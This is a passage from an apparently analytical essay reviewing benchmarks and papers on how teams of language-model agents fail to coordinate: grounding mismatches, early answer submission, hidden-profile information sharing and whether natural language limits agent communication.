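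The larger drawback of taking turns is delay. In a queue of 100 agents, the last one waits for 99 others. Agents whose changes don't overlap could skip the queue, but identifying them would again require agents to share what they are doing.

### How often real agents collide

ParallACT can't show how common these clashes are, because Mediratta and colleagues selected every pair to require coordination.

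Karthik (2026), in *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, looked at 33,596 pull requests (proposed changes awaiting approval) written by coding agents in 2,807 repositories. In 40.2% of the repositories, at least two of these were open at the same time. Karthik then merged one overlapping pair from each of 747 repositories. When the two changes came from different agents, 41.7% of the merges produced a text conflict. But pairs from different agents made up only 0.5% of all overlapping pairs, and pairs from the same agent conflicted less often. A text conflict may take a reviewer only a moment to fix, while a mismatch like the FortiSwitch one wouldn't be counted.

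All of ParallACT's teams have two agents, so one agreement is enough to settle who edits a function. With three agents, two can agree on an owner while the third, which took no part in the conversation, rewrites the same function.

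## Meaning the same thing by the same words

A message can be true and arrive in time but still mislead the agent that reads it. Suppose Andy writes that he left the milk in the second chest. Jill reads this at once but opens the wrong chest, because she counts from the door and Andy counts from the furnace. Sending the message sooner or repeating it would not have helped.

*Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) gives the standard account of grounding, or making sure that both sides mean the same thing. It divides each contribution to a conversation into two phases. One person presents an utterance, and the other accepts it by showing evidence that they understood it. The contribution is complete once both believe the listener has understood well enough for their current purposes.

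Until then, the listener may have missed the utterance, heard it imperfectly, or heard every word and misunderstood. Text messages between agents arrive letter for letter, so an agent that reads one has always "heard" it correctly, as Jill had with the chest.

Clark and Brennan observe that people look for positive evidence that they have been understood, such as a nod, an "uh huh" or a reply that makes sense as the next step, rather than assuming it until somebody complains. Somebody who reads out a book's identification number may wait to hear it repeated. Between people, this repetition shows that the listener heard correctly, but between agents that was never in doubt. Andy would have learned nothing if Jill had replied "second chest, got it", but he would have seen the problem if she had asked "the one next to the door?"

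### Half a maze each

Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Gap*, tested how well agents do this when nobody gives them a format for their messages. Two agents must find their way through a maze on a six-by-six grid. About 30% of the cells are walls, and the shortest route is usually seven to nine steps. Each agent gets a copy of the map with about half the cells hidden, and the two copies together show the whole maze. The agents move one step at a time, and only when both agree. Stepping into a wall ends the game.

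The main score gives credit for partial progress:

score = (a − b) / a

Here a is the length of the shortest route from the start to the goal, and b is the distance from the last valid position to the goal. A pair that ends three steps from the goal in an eight-step maze scores 5/8, or about 0.63. Davidson and colleagues also report how often pairs reach the goal.

Each of 32 models worked alone in two conditions before being paired with a copy of itself. In the first, it saw the complete map. In the second, it saw both half-hidden copies and had to combine them. About a third of the models did significantly worse in the second condition. Without that condition, the loss would look like a failure to communicate in the paired runs.

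Nearly all the models did worse again in pairs. Two copies of GPT-4.1 reached the goal in 23% of runs, as did two copies of Claude Sonnet 4. Two copies of GPT-4.1 mini reached it in 1%, but their average score was 0.39, so they often got part of the way before going wrong. The best pairs, two copies of Grok 3 mini and two of GPT-5, reached the goal in 82% and 97% of runs. GPT-5's few recorded failures occurred because the grading software did not recognise its names for cells, such as "r1c2" for row 1, column 2.

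Communication accounts for only part of the loss in pairs. The single agent writes out a whole route and can then review it, whereas a pair commits to each step as soon as both agents agree. A closer comparison would give one agent both half-maps and make it move step by step with no review. Davidson and colleagues ruled out a shortage of time, since failed conversations rarely reached the 50-turn limit.

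### Rows, columns and a symmetric goal

In one run between two copies of Grok 3, the first agent gave cell coordinates as row then column, the second gave them as column then row, and neither stated which order it was using.

| Cell | Contents | Who can see it | First agent's name | Second agent's name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Start | Both | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Right of the start | Open | First agent | (1, 2) | (2, 1) |
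| Below the start | Wall | Second agent | (2, 1) | (1, 2) |
| Goal | Goal | Both | (5, 5) | (5, 5) |

The first agent suggested moving right to (1, 2), the only open cell next to the start. The second replied that (1, 2) was a wall, but it was using those coordinates for the cell below the start. It suggested moving down to (2, 1) instead, which was that same wall, because the first agent had wrongly listed (2, 1) as open. The first agent accepted that (1, 2) must be a wall, although its own map showed a path there, and agreed that moving down was safe.

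Comparing the start and the goal could not reveal the mismatch, because the two ways of naming cells agree wherever the row and column numbers are equal, and only there. This is true of 6 of the 36 cells, including both the start and the goal.

The rest of the map is more informative. Apart from those six cells, the grid consists of 15 pairs of cells whose names the agents swap. Suppose that each cell is a wall with probability 0.3, independently of the others, and that the software shows it to one agent chosen at random. The two cells in a pair have different contents with probability 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, and each agent sees exactly one of them half the time. Then both agents use the same name for cells with different contents, and their maps seem to contradict each other. The chance that this happens at least once is

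1 − (1 − 0.42 × 0.5)¹⁵ ≈ 0.97

So two agents that both send their whole maps will almost always have evidence of the mismatch. The Grok agents' descriptions conflicted, even though they had been told that both maps showed the same maze, so either one agent was misreading its map or the two were naming cells differently. The word "right" was another clue for the second agent, because (1, 2) was below the start in its own system. But the agents treated the contradiction as a fact about the maze and steered around it.

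### The first message

Pairs of o3 agents reached the goal in 66% of runs and pairs of GPT-4.1 mini agents in 1%, although both models can solve the mazes alone. Davidson and colleagues compare how the two models open the conversation. In their example, o3 states that row 0, column 0 is the top left and lists every cell on its map, including the hidden ones. It asks for the contents of the missing cells, especially the two next to the start, and for its partner's position. GPT-4.1 mini describes the symbols for the start and the goal, mentions that it can move right, and asks what its partner sees nearby, but it doesn't propose a way of naming cells.

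The next table shows how often mixed pairs reached the goal, depending on which agent spoke first.

| Stronger and weaker model | Two copies of the weaker | Weaker speaks first | Stronger speaks first | Two copies of the stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 and GPT-4.1 mini | 1% | 31% | 52% | 66% |
| GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano | 5% | 51% | 65% | 97% |
| Grok 3 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 | 23% | 57% | 82% | 82% |
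| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite | 4% | 39% | 53% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash-Lite | 4% | 36% | 34% | 74% |

A stronger partner helps a lot even when it speaks second. In the first four rows, letting it speak first adds another 14 to 25 points. One reason is that the second speaker tends to imitate the first. When GPT-4.1 mini opened by suggesting a move to the right, o3 used coordinates in its reply but proposed only the next step instead of setting out its whole map.

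Gemini 2.5 Pro is the exception. It often sends very short messages, which worked well enough with a copy of itself but not with Flash-Lite. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model that writes more, was a better partner for Flash-Lite. So what an agent puts in its opening message may matter more than how capable the agent is.

Davidson and colleagues also tested what they call relay inference, in which o3 wrote only the opening message and a second copy of the weaker model then replaced it. This substantially raised the scores of both GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, even though o3 had seen only half the map and could not have given away the route. The reverse arrangement, in which two weak agents started and o3 took over later, worked less well, and o3 helped less the longer they had been talking.

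The coordinate system may not be the only reason for this, because o3 also shares half the map in its message and asks for the other half. A scripted first line that stated only how to name cells would separate the two effects, but Davidson and colleagues didn't try one.

The first version, *The Collaboration Gap* (2025), has the same scores for pairs but explains them mainly through example conversations. The 2026 version adds statistics from 50 runs of each of 53 pairings. Language models labelled whether each agent agreed on the start and goal, shared its map and merged the two maps, and how early the pair merged them. The resulting grounding score runs from 0 to 1 and correlates fairly strongly with success (r = 0.69). Runs in which agents planned more than three moves ahead scored 0.75 on average, compared with 0.47 for the rest. Planning ahead did not help pairs with a grounding score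 of 0, but it improved results by about 0.24 for pairs with a grounding score of 1.

The wording is more cautious too, and the paper warns against reading these correlations as causes. The score also mostly measures whether agents exchanged information, which is useful to know but isn't grounding in Clark and Brennan's sense. Only two of its eight points are for agreeing on the start and goal, and the other six are for sharing and merging maps. The two Grok agents agreed on the start and goal and sent each other their maps, so they would apparently get at least four points for a conversation in which they misunderstood each other completely.

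### Three walls of one building

Two agents can also describe the same object differently and both be right, because each sees it from a different side. *CRAFT* (Nath, VanderHoeven and Krishnaswamy, 2026) has three agents, called directors, tell a fourth, the builder, how to build a structure of coloured blocks on a three-by-three grid, up to three layers high. Each director sees one wall of the finished structure, and the builder sees only what it has built so far. A large block covers two neighbouring cells. A director looking at its long side sees a block two cells wide, while one looking at its end sees a small block. Both describe it accurately, so the builder receives two different instructions for the same block.

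Nath and colleagues tested 15 models as directors on 20 structures, with GPT-4o mini always as the builder. A game lasts 20 turns. On each turn, one to three directors speak and the builder then adds or removes one block or asks for clarification. Three sets of questions, which a language model answers, divide the possible failures:

- Spatial errors occur in a director's private reasoning, for example when it picks the wrong layer for a missing block.
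- Belief errors occur in its message, when it repeats what others have said, fails to use what only it can see or ignores a conflict with another director.
- Pragmatic errors belong to the group, when the messages together don't tell the builder enough to find a correct move.

The score for the directors' messages taken together was much lower when the builder didn't go on to make a recommended move. The scores for the directors' reasoning and individual messages were about the same either way, so three messages that are good individually can still be confusing together.

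The newer models didn't do reliably better. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest average progress score, 0.675, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.285, well below the 0.631 of Mistral-7B, a small model from 2024. The proprietary models reasoned better about space and wrote better messages than the open models, but their average score was lower (0.387 against 0.525). Nath and colleagues attribute this to what they call correction spirals. Directors that made fuller use of their own view also asked the builder to remove more blocks, and different directors could ask for different blocks to be removed. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 directed, 40% of the builder's moves were removals, about 27 percentage points more than the board required.

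The ranking should be read with some caution. To keep the builder's own mistakes out of the results, the software gives it up to five moves that are certain to bring the structure closer to completion. A builder that ignored every message and always took a move from that list would make steady progress, so vague directors may do well because their messages don't steer it away from a good move. The builder also sees only the current turn's messages, so by the time it gets an answer to a question, it can no longer see the earlier discussion. When people did a similar task, one group needed 23 turns of conversation to settle a single move, which would be impossible in this setup.

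### A picture and a manual

*COMMA* (Ossowski, Maqbool and colleagues, 2024) instead divides the work between a solver, who sees a picture of a puzzle and can press its buttons, and an expert, who has the instruction manual but can't see the puzzle. The idea comes from a party game about defusing a bomb. There are ten puzzles with 100 starting positions each. A pair has ten turns and may make three mistakes.

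Scores include partial credit. Pairs of o4-mini agents averaged 54%, pairs of GPT-4o 42% and pairs of Gemini 2.0 Flash 33%. Pressing valid buttons at random scored 19%, better than two open models trained to reason at length before answering. Human solvers with GPT-4o as the expert scored 69%, but they were the researchers who had designed the puzzles, and they played only ten rounds of each.

COMMA's keypad puzzle depends most on grounding. The solver has to describe four unfamiliar symbols well enough for the expert to find them in the manual. GPT-4o pairs scored 27% and the human solvers 60%. Some of that difference comes from perception, since a solver that misperceives a symbol can't describe it correctly. COMMA's main results don't include a single agent with both the picture and the manual, so they can't separate perception errors from grounding errors.

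Ossowski and colleagues also used a language model to sort the errors into four types. In one type, an agent confuses its role with its partner's, and in another, it repeats an action that has already failed. "Misinterpretation" means that the solver misreads part of the puzzle, such as the colour of a wire, and "miscommunication" means that one agent doesn't follow the other's instructions. Misinterpretation and miscommunication were o4-mini's most common errors. Neither fits the coordinate mix-up, in which both agents read their maps, listened and tried to cooperate.

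In a further test, each agent saw only the latest message. GPT-4o's overall score fell from 42% to 36%, mostly because of one puzzle, a maze, where its score fell from 33% to 3%. Pairs can solve many of the other puzzles almost as well without remembering earlier messages, so COMMA is less of a test of building shared understanding than its format suggests.

### Language or habit

English has no trouble expressing what the Grok agents left out. To name cells by number, an agent has to choose which corner to count from, whether to start at 0 or 1, and whether the row or the column comes first. That makes 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 systems, so four bits are enough to pick one, and o3 does it in a few words. Weaker agents can follow the system once somebody has set it out. For mazes, then, the trouble looks much more like a habit than a limit of language. (On the same task, Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026),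 in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, also improved results by having agents exchange calibrated probabilities instead of only their preferred moves.)

*Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) cites a similar finding by Shaikh and colleagues, that language models do less than people to establish common ground and tend to assume they already have it. The maze instructions probably made this worse by telling agents that the game was timed and would go on a leader board, "so hurry up!" Clark and Brennan note that people under time pressure also phrase things more hastily, but people can count on their listeners to ask for clarification.

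Even people don't always ask what the other person means. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) describes conversations in which people whose maps show different numbers of the same landmark can seem to understand each other while meaning different places. The evidence is only suggestive, because a language model did much of the labelling.

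An opening message settles only the ambiguities that its sender can foresee. A director in CRAFT may not realise that a block it sees as large looks small to a colleague. In such cases, an agent has to notice a contradiction and suspect that the wording is the cause. Grok 3 mini did this in one maze. When its partner, Gemini 2.5 Flash, claimed that a cell was a wall, Grok 3 mini pointed out that the map Gemini had sent earlier showed a path there. Gemini checked and found that it had misread its own map. Stronger models may do this more often. When the second speaker was a strong model, the odds that a disagreement concerned strategy or the meaning of terms were 61% higher than when it was a medium one.

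Agents can also seek too much confirmation. Pairs of Claude Sonnet 4 agents sometimes got stuck asking each other to confirm the last move instead of proposing the next one. Clark and Brennan noted that this could in principle go on forever, since every "yes" is another utterance that might need confirming. People avoid this because a sensible next step shows that they understood the last one.

There is little evidence on whether 2026 models have better habits. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) cites a survey of 448 papers that found few ways of evaluating how language models build shared understanding during a conversation. The maze may no longer be a hard enough test, since GPT-5 did almost as well in pairs as alone, even on ten-by-ten grids. Code still seems to be hard enough, judging by the ParallACT pairs whose halves merged cleanly but didn't fit together. Programmers can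 easily check that they mean the same thing by sending an example. If the agent working on the FortiSwitch scanner writes that its code will output `fortiswitch-108e`, its partner can run its own code on that exact text to see whether it works.

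## When the information arrives and is not used

A team can still fail after every fact has reached the agent that needs it, because the agent must also integrate the facts, a step Chu and Shen call utilization. If agents usually receive enough information and still get the answer wrong, the bottleneck is the models' reasoning, and better questions and faster channels won't help much. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) make the strongest case for this view in the conference version of *Silo-Bench*, where they conclude that agents are "competent communicators but poor distributed reasoners".

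### Splitting a problem among 100 agents

The benchmark has 30 tasks at three levels of required communication. At the first level, agents combine simple results. To find the largest number in a list, for example, each agent can send the largest number in its own part to a single agent. At the second level, each agent depends mainly on its neighbours. An agent that computes a running total needs the total of all the parts before its own, so each agent passes the total so far to the next. The third level includes sorting, where any number may belong in any position and an agent may need data from all the others.

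Zhang and colleagues ran every task with 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 agents, three types of channel and three open-weight models, for a total of 1,620 experiments. The amount of data grew with the team, so each agent's share stayed the same size. They told the agents that none of them had enough information alone, but did not tell them who should do what. Each team had up to 100 rounds.

| Success rate | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen3-Next-80B |
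|---|---|---|---|
| Level I (combining results) | 62.0% | 27.4% | 20.7% |
| Level II (neighbours) | 35.1% | 14.5% | 2.9% |
| Level III (everyone with everyone) | 11.7% | 8.8% | 1.0% |
| Teams of 2 | 61.2% | 34.4% | 17.2% |
| Teams of 100 | 18.1% | 6.4% | 1.3% |
| Average | 36.9% | 16.9% | 8.2% |

To separate the cost of teamwork from the difficulty of the tasks, Zhang and colleagues also gave all the data to one agent. They define the relative coordination cost as

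RCC = 1 − S_team / S_single

where S_team and S_single are the success rates of the team and the single agent. On the third level, with the data for ten agents, GPT-OSS completed 60.0% of the tasks alone and 9.0% as a team. The relative cost is 1 − 9.0/60.0 = 0.85, so teamwork lost 85% of the single agent's successes. The coordination gap for the same two figures is 51 points.

The two measures can move in opposite directions. On the first level, going from two GPT-OSS agents to 100 raises the relative loss from 15% to 50% but shrinks the gap from 15 points to 10. Both changes occur because the single agent has to read all the extra data, and its success rate falls from 97% to 20%. The higher relative loss therefore need not mean that coordination is getting much worse.

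The published success rates are also inconsistent. Pairs of GPT-OSS agents succeed about 62% of the time, averaged over the levels, in the results used to calculate the relative cost, but 34% in the table above. Using the lower figure would raise the average relative cost for pairs from 31% to 61%. Teams lose a lot either way, but neither figure shows whether the agents lacked information or misused it.

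### Nearly right answers

The main evidence for misuse is a second score, which gives credit for partly correct answers. On the first level, DeepSeek's teams had a partial score of 88.0% but a success rate of 62.0%. Zhang and colleagues take the 26-point difference to mean that the agents held nearly all the information they needed and failed to combine it.

But the partial score is calculated from the answers agents submit, not from the information they received. On the first level, it is the share of agents whose answer is close enough to the correct one. If the task is to average a long list, an agent that has heard from only half the team will usually come close, and so will one that has heard from everyone but makes a small arithmetic error, so both get the same credit. Some of the difference may also come from runs in which nearly all the agents were right, because a run counts as a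 full success only if every agent is right.

On the third level, success falls to zero in teams of 50 or more, while the partial score is still between 8% and 16%. For sorting, the partial score is the longest correctly ordered stretch, possibly with gaps, as a share of the whole list. An agent that received a tenth of the numbers and sorted them perfectly would score about 10%, and it would have failed because of the missing numbers rather than poor integration.

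### Answering too soon

The logs are better evidence, since they record which messages reached each agent. Zhang and colleagues classified about 300 runs, of which roughly half succeeded, and found three kinds of failure:

- In 37.2% of runs, an agent submitted its answer before hearing from enough of the others.
- In 29.9%, the agents submitted different answers.
- In 28.6%, an agent had all the data and still computed the wrong answer.

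The percentages are shares of all runs, including successful ones, and a run can belong to several categories. There were 112 runs with an early submission and 148 failures, so stopping too soon may have contributed to as many as three-quarters of the failures.

In one of these runs, 100 agents had to compute a checksum, a number that depends on every block of data. Agent 77 submitted 208 after receiving data from 28 agents. The correct answer was 114. The agent could not have worked this out from those 28 blocks, because each missing block can change the result.

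Zhang and colleagues count this as a reasoning failure because the agent misjudged whether it had enough information. That describes the decision fairly, but the agent also lacked information when it answered. A simple rule against submitting before every agent has reported would have supplied that information without improving the model's arithmetic. The largest category therefore supports the communication view at least as much as the rival one.

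Early submission also harms the rest of the team. Once an agent has submitted, it gets no more messages and takes no more turns, so a colleague who still needs its data can't ask for it. Of the 90 runs in which agents gave different answers, 67 also had an early submission. The cause is unclear in the other 23, since agents can disagree when they have different data or when they calculate differently.

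The computation errors are the clearest cases of failed integration. One agent received complete data from all its peers, counted how many numbers fell within a range, and submitted 619 instead of 620. Such errors occurred in 86 runs, but 45 of those also had an early submission. In the other 41, about 14% of all runs, no agent submitted early, and an agent with all the data still got the answer wrong.

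Integration gets harder when agents send raw data instead of partial results. GPT-OSS failed 80% of the first-level tasks when it had to read 100 agents' data by itself, and a team member that collects everyone's raw data faces the same problem. If the task is to find the largest number and the others each send only their own largest, the collector only has to compare 100 numbers. On the third level, no run succeeded when one agent received more than one and a half times the average number of messages, while a third of the other runs succeeded. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the collecting agent had more data than it could process.

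Agents in successful runs sent slightly more messages than those in failed runs (31 per agent versus 27) and finished in fewer rounds (8 versus 13). When Zhang and colleagues added a round for discussing strategy before agents exchanged any data, DeepSeek's success rate rose from 39.9% to 47.2% on the second level and from 11.5% to 17.8% on the third. With about 60 runs per level, those gains could be due to chance, but if they are real, they came from agents discussing who would do what.

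### Teams with nothing to calculate

Integration matters less in tasks where agents only have to organise themselves. *AGENTSNET* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025) placed agents in a network where each could message only its neighbours. The tasks included electing one leader, forming pairs, and dividing into groups so that no two neighbours were in the same one. Every agent gave its final answer after a fixed number of rounds, usually four to six for the tasks that depend on neighbours.

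With 4 to 16 agents, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 80% of these problems, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 70% and o4-mini 53%. Most models easily got all the agents to agree on a 0 or a 1. They did worse when the agents had to choose coordinators so that every connected pair included at least one, with no unnecessary coordinators. The best model solved 73% of those problems. Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older model, solved almost none of the problems with 100 agents.

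In some transcripts, teams agreed on a strategy so late that they had no rounds left to carry it out. In others, agents chose a strategy in their private reasoning and followed it to the end without telling their neighbours. Those neighbours did not fail to integrate the plan, because they never received it.

Two agents, Kyle and Dorothy, failed in a similar way when they had to find partners. In the second round, each told the other that it was going to pair up with somebody else. Both arrangements fell through, but neither agent told the other. They finished without partners, although they were neighbours and one more message from either would have been enough for them to pair up. Each should perhaps have suspected that the other's news was out of date.

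In another run, an agent did ignore messages it had received. Three agents had correctly worked out that all four members of their network were connected to one another, and had agreed that three of them would be coordinators. In the last round, the fourth agent, Jeremy, contradicted the earlier messages by announcing that everybody was connected only to Jeremy. Two of the others accepted this and changed their answers, and the team failed. Grötschla and colleagues don't report how often each kind of failure occurred.

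In *When 20 Agents Fail to Sort*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied only sorting, with the numbers split among the agents. Five of the seven researchers had also worked on *Silo-Bench*, but they describe the failures differently here. The agents lost track of the shared state, used different conventions, and didn't stop consistently. Success improved substantially when agents described their data to each other early and checked the result before making a single final submission. Neither change makes a model better at sorting, so the improvement is hard to explain if integration was the main obstacle.

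### Facts that only one person knows

Psychologists have studied a related problem, called the hidden profile, in groups of people since the 1980s. In a hidden profile, the facts that everyone knows favour one option, but the full set of facts favours another. The group can find the better option only by sharing the facts that not everyone knows.

*Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) gives an example in which three people choose between A and B. Seven facts favour A and four favour B, all equally convincing. Everyone knows all four facts for B and one of the facts for A. Each person also knows two facts for A that nobody else knows. On their own, each person should therefore prefer B by four to three, but together they should prefer A by seven to four.

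Stasser and Titus expected discussion to leave out many of the hidden facts because people tend to bring up facts that support what they already prefer, and because a fact is more likely to come up if more people know it. Suppose each member of a group of four has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact that all four know comes up with probability 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%, while a fact that only one member knows comes up 30% of the time.

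In one experiment, groups of four students chose among three candidates for student president. The best candidate had eight good points and the other two had four each. In one condition, each student read only two of the best candidate's good points, but all four of a rival's. Each group had all the information among its members, but tended to choose whichever candidate most of them had preferred at the start. When every member had the full descriptions, groups chose the best candidate 83% of the time, according to Open Textbooks for Hong Kong.

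These groups could have failed because nobody mentioned the hidden facts or because the other members ignored them when they were mentioned. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, found evidence for the first explanation. Groups of three had to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. Half the information was given to all three members, and the other half was divided among them. They spent more of the discussion on what they all knew, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions.

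### Hidden profiles for language models

Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, turned hidden profiles into a benchmark, HiddenBench, with 65 tasks. In one task, four agents have to choose where to send people in an emergency. They all know that West City has hotels with supplies and lies across a bridge, that East Town has shelter and volunteers and lies beyond a tunnel, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Each agent also knows one more fact:

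- The river is just below the bridge.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A massive fire is blocking the supply truck.

The first two facts together rule out the bridge, and the last two rule out the tunnel. The answer is North Hill, which people can still reach by road. None of the four facts looks decisive alone, so an agent has little reason to mention its own. The agents also don't know that their information differs.

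Across 15 models, teams chose correctly 30.1% of the time, while single agents with all the facts did so 80.7% of the time. That is a gap of about 51 points, or a relative drop of 63%. Larger groups did worse. The models that did best alone were not reliably the best in teams.

People have the same trouble, though apparently less of it. On three of the tasks, human accuracy rose from 12.5% before discussion to 38.5% afterwards, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts, so discussion closed about half of the gap. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 0.8% to 23.3%, compared with 73.3% when it had all the facts, so discussion closed less than a third of the gap.

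Li and colleagues conclude that agents can use the hidden facts once a teammate discloses them, and that the problem is getting agents to disclose them. Structured communication substantially improved the results, which fits that explanation. The single agent's 80.7% is weaker evidence for it, because that agent reads everything before taking a side, whereas a team member may hear about the dam after all four agents have settled on the bridge.

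It can also be hard to tell an ignored fact from a missing one. Suppose the second agent mentions the dam and the team still chooses the bridge. If nobody has said how high the river is, the others may reasonably think the bridge will survive, even though they seem to have ignored the warning. The team has failed to use a fact only if the transcript mentions both the dam and the river's height.

The way the benchmark was built also favours this conclusion. GPT-4.1 wrote 57 of the 65 tasks, and Li and colleagues kept only those that GPT-4.1 got right at least 80% of the time with all the facts and at most 20% without them. This selects problems that are easy to solve once the facts are together, so most failures must have another cause. *Silo-Bench* has no such filter and includes problems that a single agent usually gets wrong. This difference may partly explain why the two benchmarks disagree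 about integration.

### Debates in which everyone sees everything

In debates between agents, missing information seems to be a minor problem. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, examined 3,211 failed debates on subjects ranging from medicine to programming. Language models labelled the errors, and one debate could have several labels. Only 29 debates, fewer than 1%, were labelled "poor information sharing", while 94.9% had recovery failures, in which the group doesn't correct a mistake.

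We can learn little from this about teams whose members have different information. Agents in these debates mostly read the same question, so they usually had few private facts to withhold. From the second round, the software showed each agent the others' answers, confidence and explanations, so an agent couldn't forget to pass on its answer. Pitre and colleagues note that their collection doesn't fully cover software teams or agents that work through shared files.

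Some debates did give information to only certain agents, but the failures there could fall under other labels. The researchers found 300 debates in which agents ignored evidence or didn't share it, and 393 in which the division of roles or access left information missing or caused poor coordination. Each label covers several problems, so adding these counts to the 29 would overstate how often agents failed to tell each other something, though 29 alone is certainly too low.

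The 94.9% is also less surprising given how Pitre and colleagues selected the debates. Standard debates ended as soon as the agents agreed, and the researchers kept only those that went beyond the first round and ended with a wrong answer. So in most of them the agents must have disagreed, talked and still got it wrong, which is nearly the definition of a recovery failure.

Better evidence that agents disregard what they are told comes from debates in which a minority was right at the start. In 13.5% of all debates, at least one agent began with the correct answer but the group finished with a wrong one. The minority's answer won in 5.8%. With seven agents, the figures were 17.7% and 2.5%. Still, an answer is less useful than a fact like the height of the river, because the agent that gave it may have had no better argument than the others.

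Even in these debates, extra information helped more than reorganising the team. On two sets of questions that require facts from several sources, letting agents look up evidence cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. Going from three agents to seven, assigning roles or adding a supervisor did not significantly change overall failures. However, no agent had the evidence before the lookup, so the agents could not have got it from each other.

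To find out which parts of a message matter, Chun and Ahmed (2026), in *What Do Agents Communicate?*, sorted the text that agents exchanged into answers, reasoning, checks, references to another agent's work and statements that an answer hadn't changed. They then reran the discussions with one kind of text masked. The results varied widely. For one model, masking the reasoning raised the mathematics score by 18 points in one type of team and lowered it by 19 in another.

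Some of the reported effects can't be changes in overall accuracy. One type of team solved 34.9% of the programming problems, and masking its "unchanged" statements supposedly added 70.4 points, which would put its accuracy above 100%. The figures may be relative changes, but fewer than 1% of that team's messages contained such a statement, too few to explain so large an effect. The agents all read the same problem, and none of the five kinds of text covers what an agent has or what it is doing. An experiment for the kitchen would have to mask "I have the sugar cane" and "I'm making the stew" separately.

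## Is natural language itself the limit?

Some researchers blame the medium. Language models compute with long lists of numbers, but agents usually have to put whatever they tell each other into words. Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?*, argue that this makes teams of agents drift apart, and that better prompts or more rounds of conversation can't fix it. Their case has four steps:

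1. A model's internal state holds more than the words it writes.
2. Turning that state into text loses some of it.
3. The partner needs what the text leaves out.
4. Another medium would keep it.

### From numbers to words and back

A model's internal state can hold far more information than the tokens it writes. For every token it reads, a model computes a vector, or list of numbers, at each of its layers. In Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, a vector has 4,096 entries, while a token is one choice from about 150,000, or roughly 17 bits. Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, calculate that one vector from this model could convey as much as 377 tokens, assuming that meanings correspond to directions in the space of possible vectors. That is an upper limit on what a vector could hold, and most of it may be irrelevant to the partner's task.

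The model also computes all of these numbers from text. A second copy of the same model that reads the same text arrives at the same state, so an agent loses information when it summarises its transcript for a copy of itself, but not when it forwards the whole transcript.

For the second step, Zhou and colleagues treat writing as a function f that turns an internal state h into text. Several states can produce the same sentence, so a reader can only guess which one the writer was in. They measure the error as

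δ = ‖h − f⁻¹(f(h))‖

where f⁻¹ is the reader's reconstruction. They argue that these errors accumulate over a conversation and can't all be removed while agents rely on ordinary language.

But δ measures how far apart two internal states are, and Jill doesn't need to be in the same state as Andy. If Andy writes that Bob has the sugar cane, Jill can go to the right cook even if the rest of her picture of the kitchen is quite different from Andy's. The message only has to keep everything that bears on the joint answer, and the reporting loss measures whether it does. Errors don't have to accumulate either, since agents can copy a function's name exactly through ten messages or check it against the file.

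Zhou and colleagues report no experiments of their own. In their view, the basic problem is that language is unsuited to precisely aligning internal states, not that it lacks "expressive capacity." They also object that developers train models to predict the next token, which doesn't teach them to track roles or partners. That may well be right, but it is a reason to change the training. Chen and colleagues' Minecraft agents improved after training of this kind while still exchanging facts in fixed fields.

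### Naming an action or giving a probability

The third step, that the partner needs what the text leaves out, is sometimes true of very short messages. Shi and colleagues show this with a puzzle in which Alice and Bob have to answer yes or no. It depends on three hidden bits, which can be thought of as coins that count as +1 for heads and −1 for tails. Alice sees the first and third coins, and Bob sees the second. The probability that "yes" is correct is

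p = 0.50 + 0.20·b₁ + 0.15·b₁b₂ + 0.10·b₁b₂b₃

where b₁, b₂ and b₃ are the three coins. This table shows the four cases in which the first coin is heads.

| Second coin (Bob) | Third coin (Alice) | Probability of yes | Best answer | Answer if they name only actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Heads | 0.95 | Yes | Yes |
| Heads | Tails | 0.75 | Yes | Yes |
| Tails | Tails | 0.65 | Yes | Yes |
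| Tails | Heads | 0.45 | No | Yes |

For the last row, suppose Alice and Bob exchange probabilities. Alice can't use her third coin yet, because its effect depends on Bob's coin, so she says 0.70. Bob works out that her first coin is heads. His own is tails, so he subtracts 0.15 and says 0.55. Alice now knows that Bob's coin is tails, so she subtracts another 0.10 and gets 0.45, which makes the answer no.

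If they name only their preferred answers, Alice says yes. Bob also says yes, but he would have said so however his coin landed, because his estimate would have been either 0.85 or 0.55. Alice therefore learns nothing from him, and more rounds wouldn't change either answer. When the first coin is tails, all the probabilities and answers are reversed, so the team chooses the worse answer in a quarter of all cases.

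The harm is smaller than it sounds, because in those cases the better answer is right only 55% of the time. Overall, a team that names actions is right 70% of the time, compared with 72.5% for a team that exchanges probabilities.

None of this is evidence against language, because "0.55" is text. Alice could also have written "heads, heads" in her first message and let Bob work out the answer. Probabilities work here only because each sequence of coins produces a different number, so the partner can infer the sequence from the number. If the first weight were zero, Alice and Bob would both say 50% whatever they saw. They would then be in the same position as Chu and Shen's two agents with the connectors.

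### Probabilities in the maze

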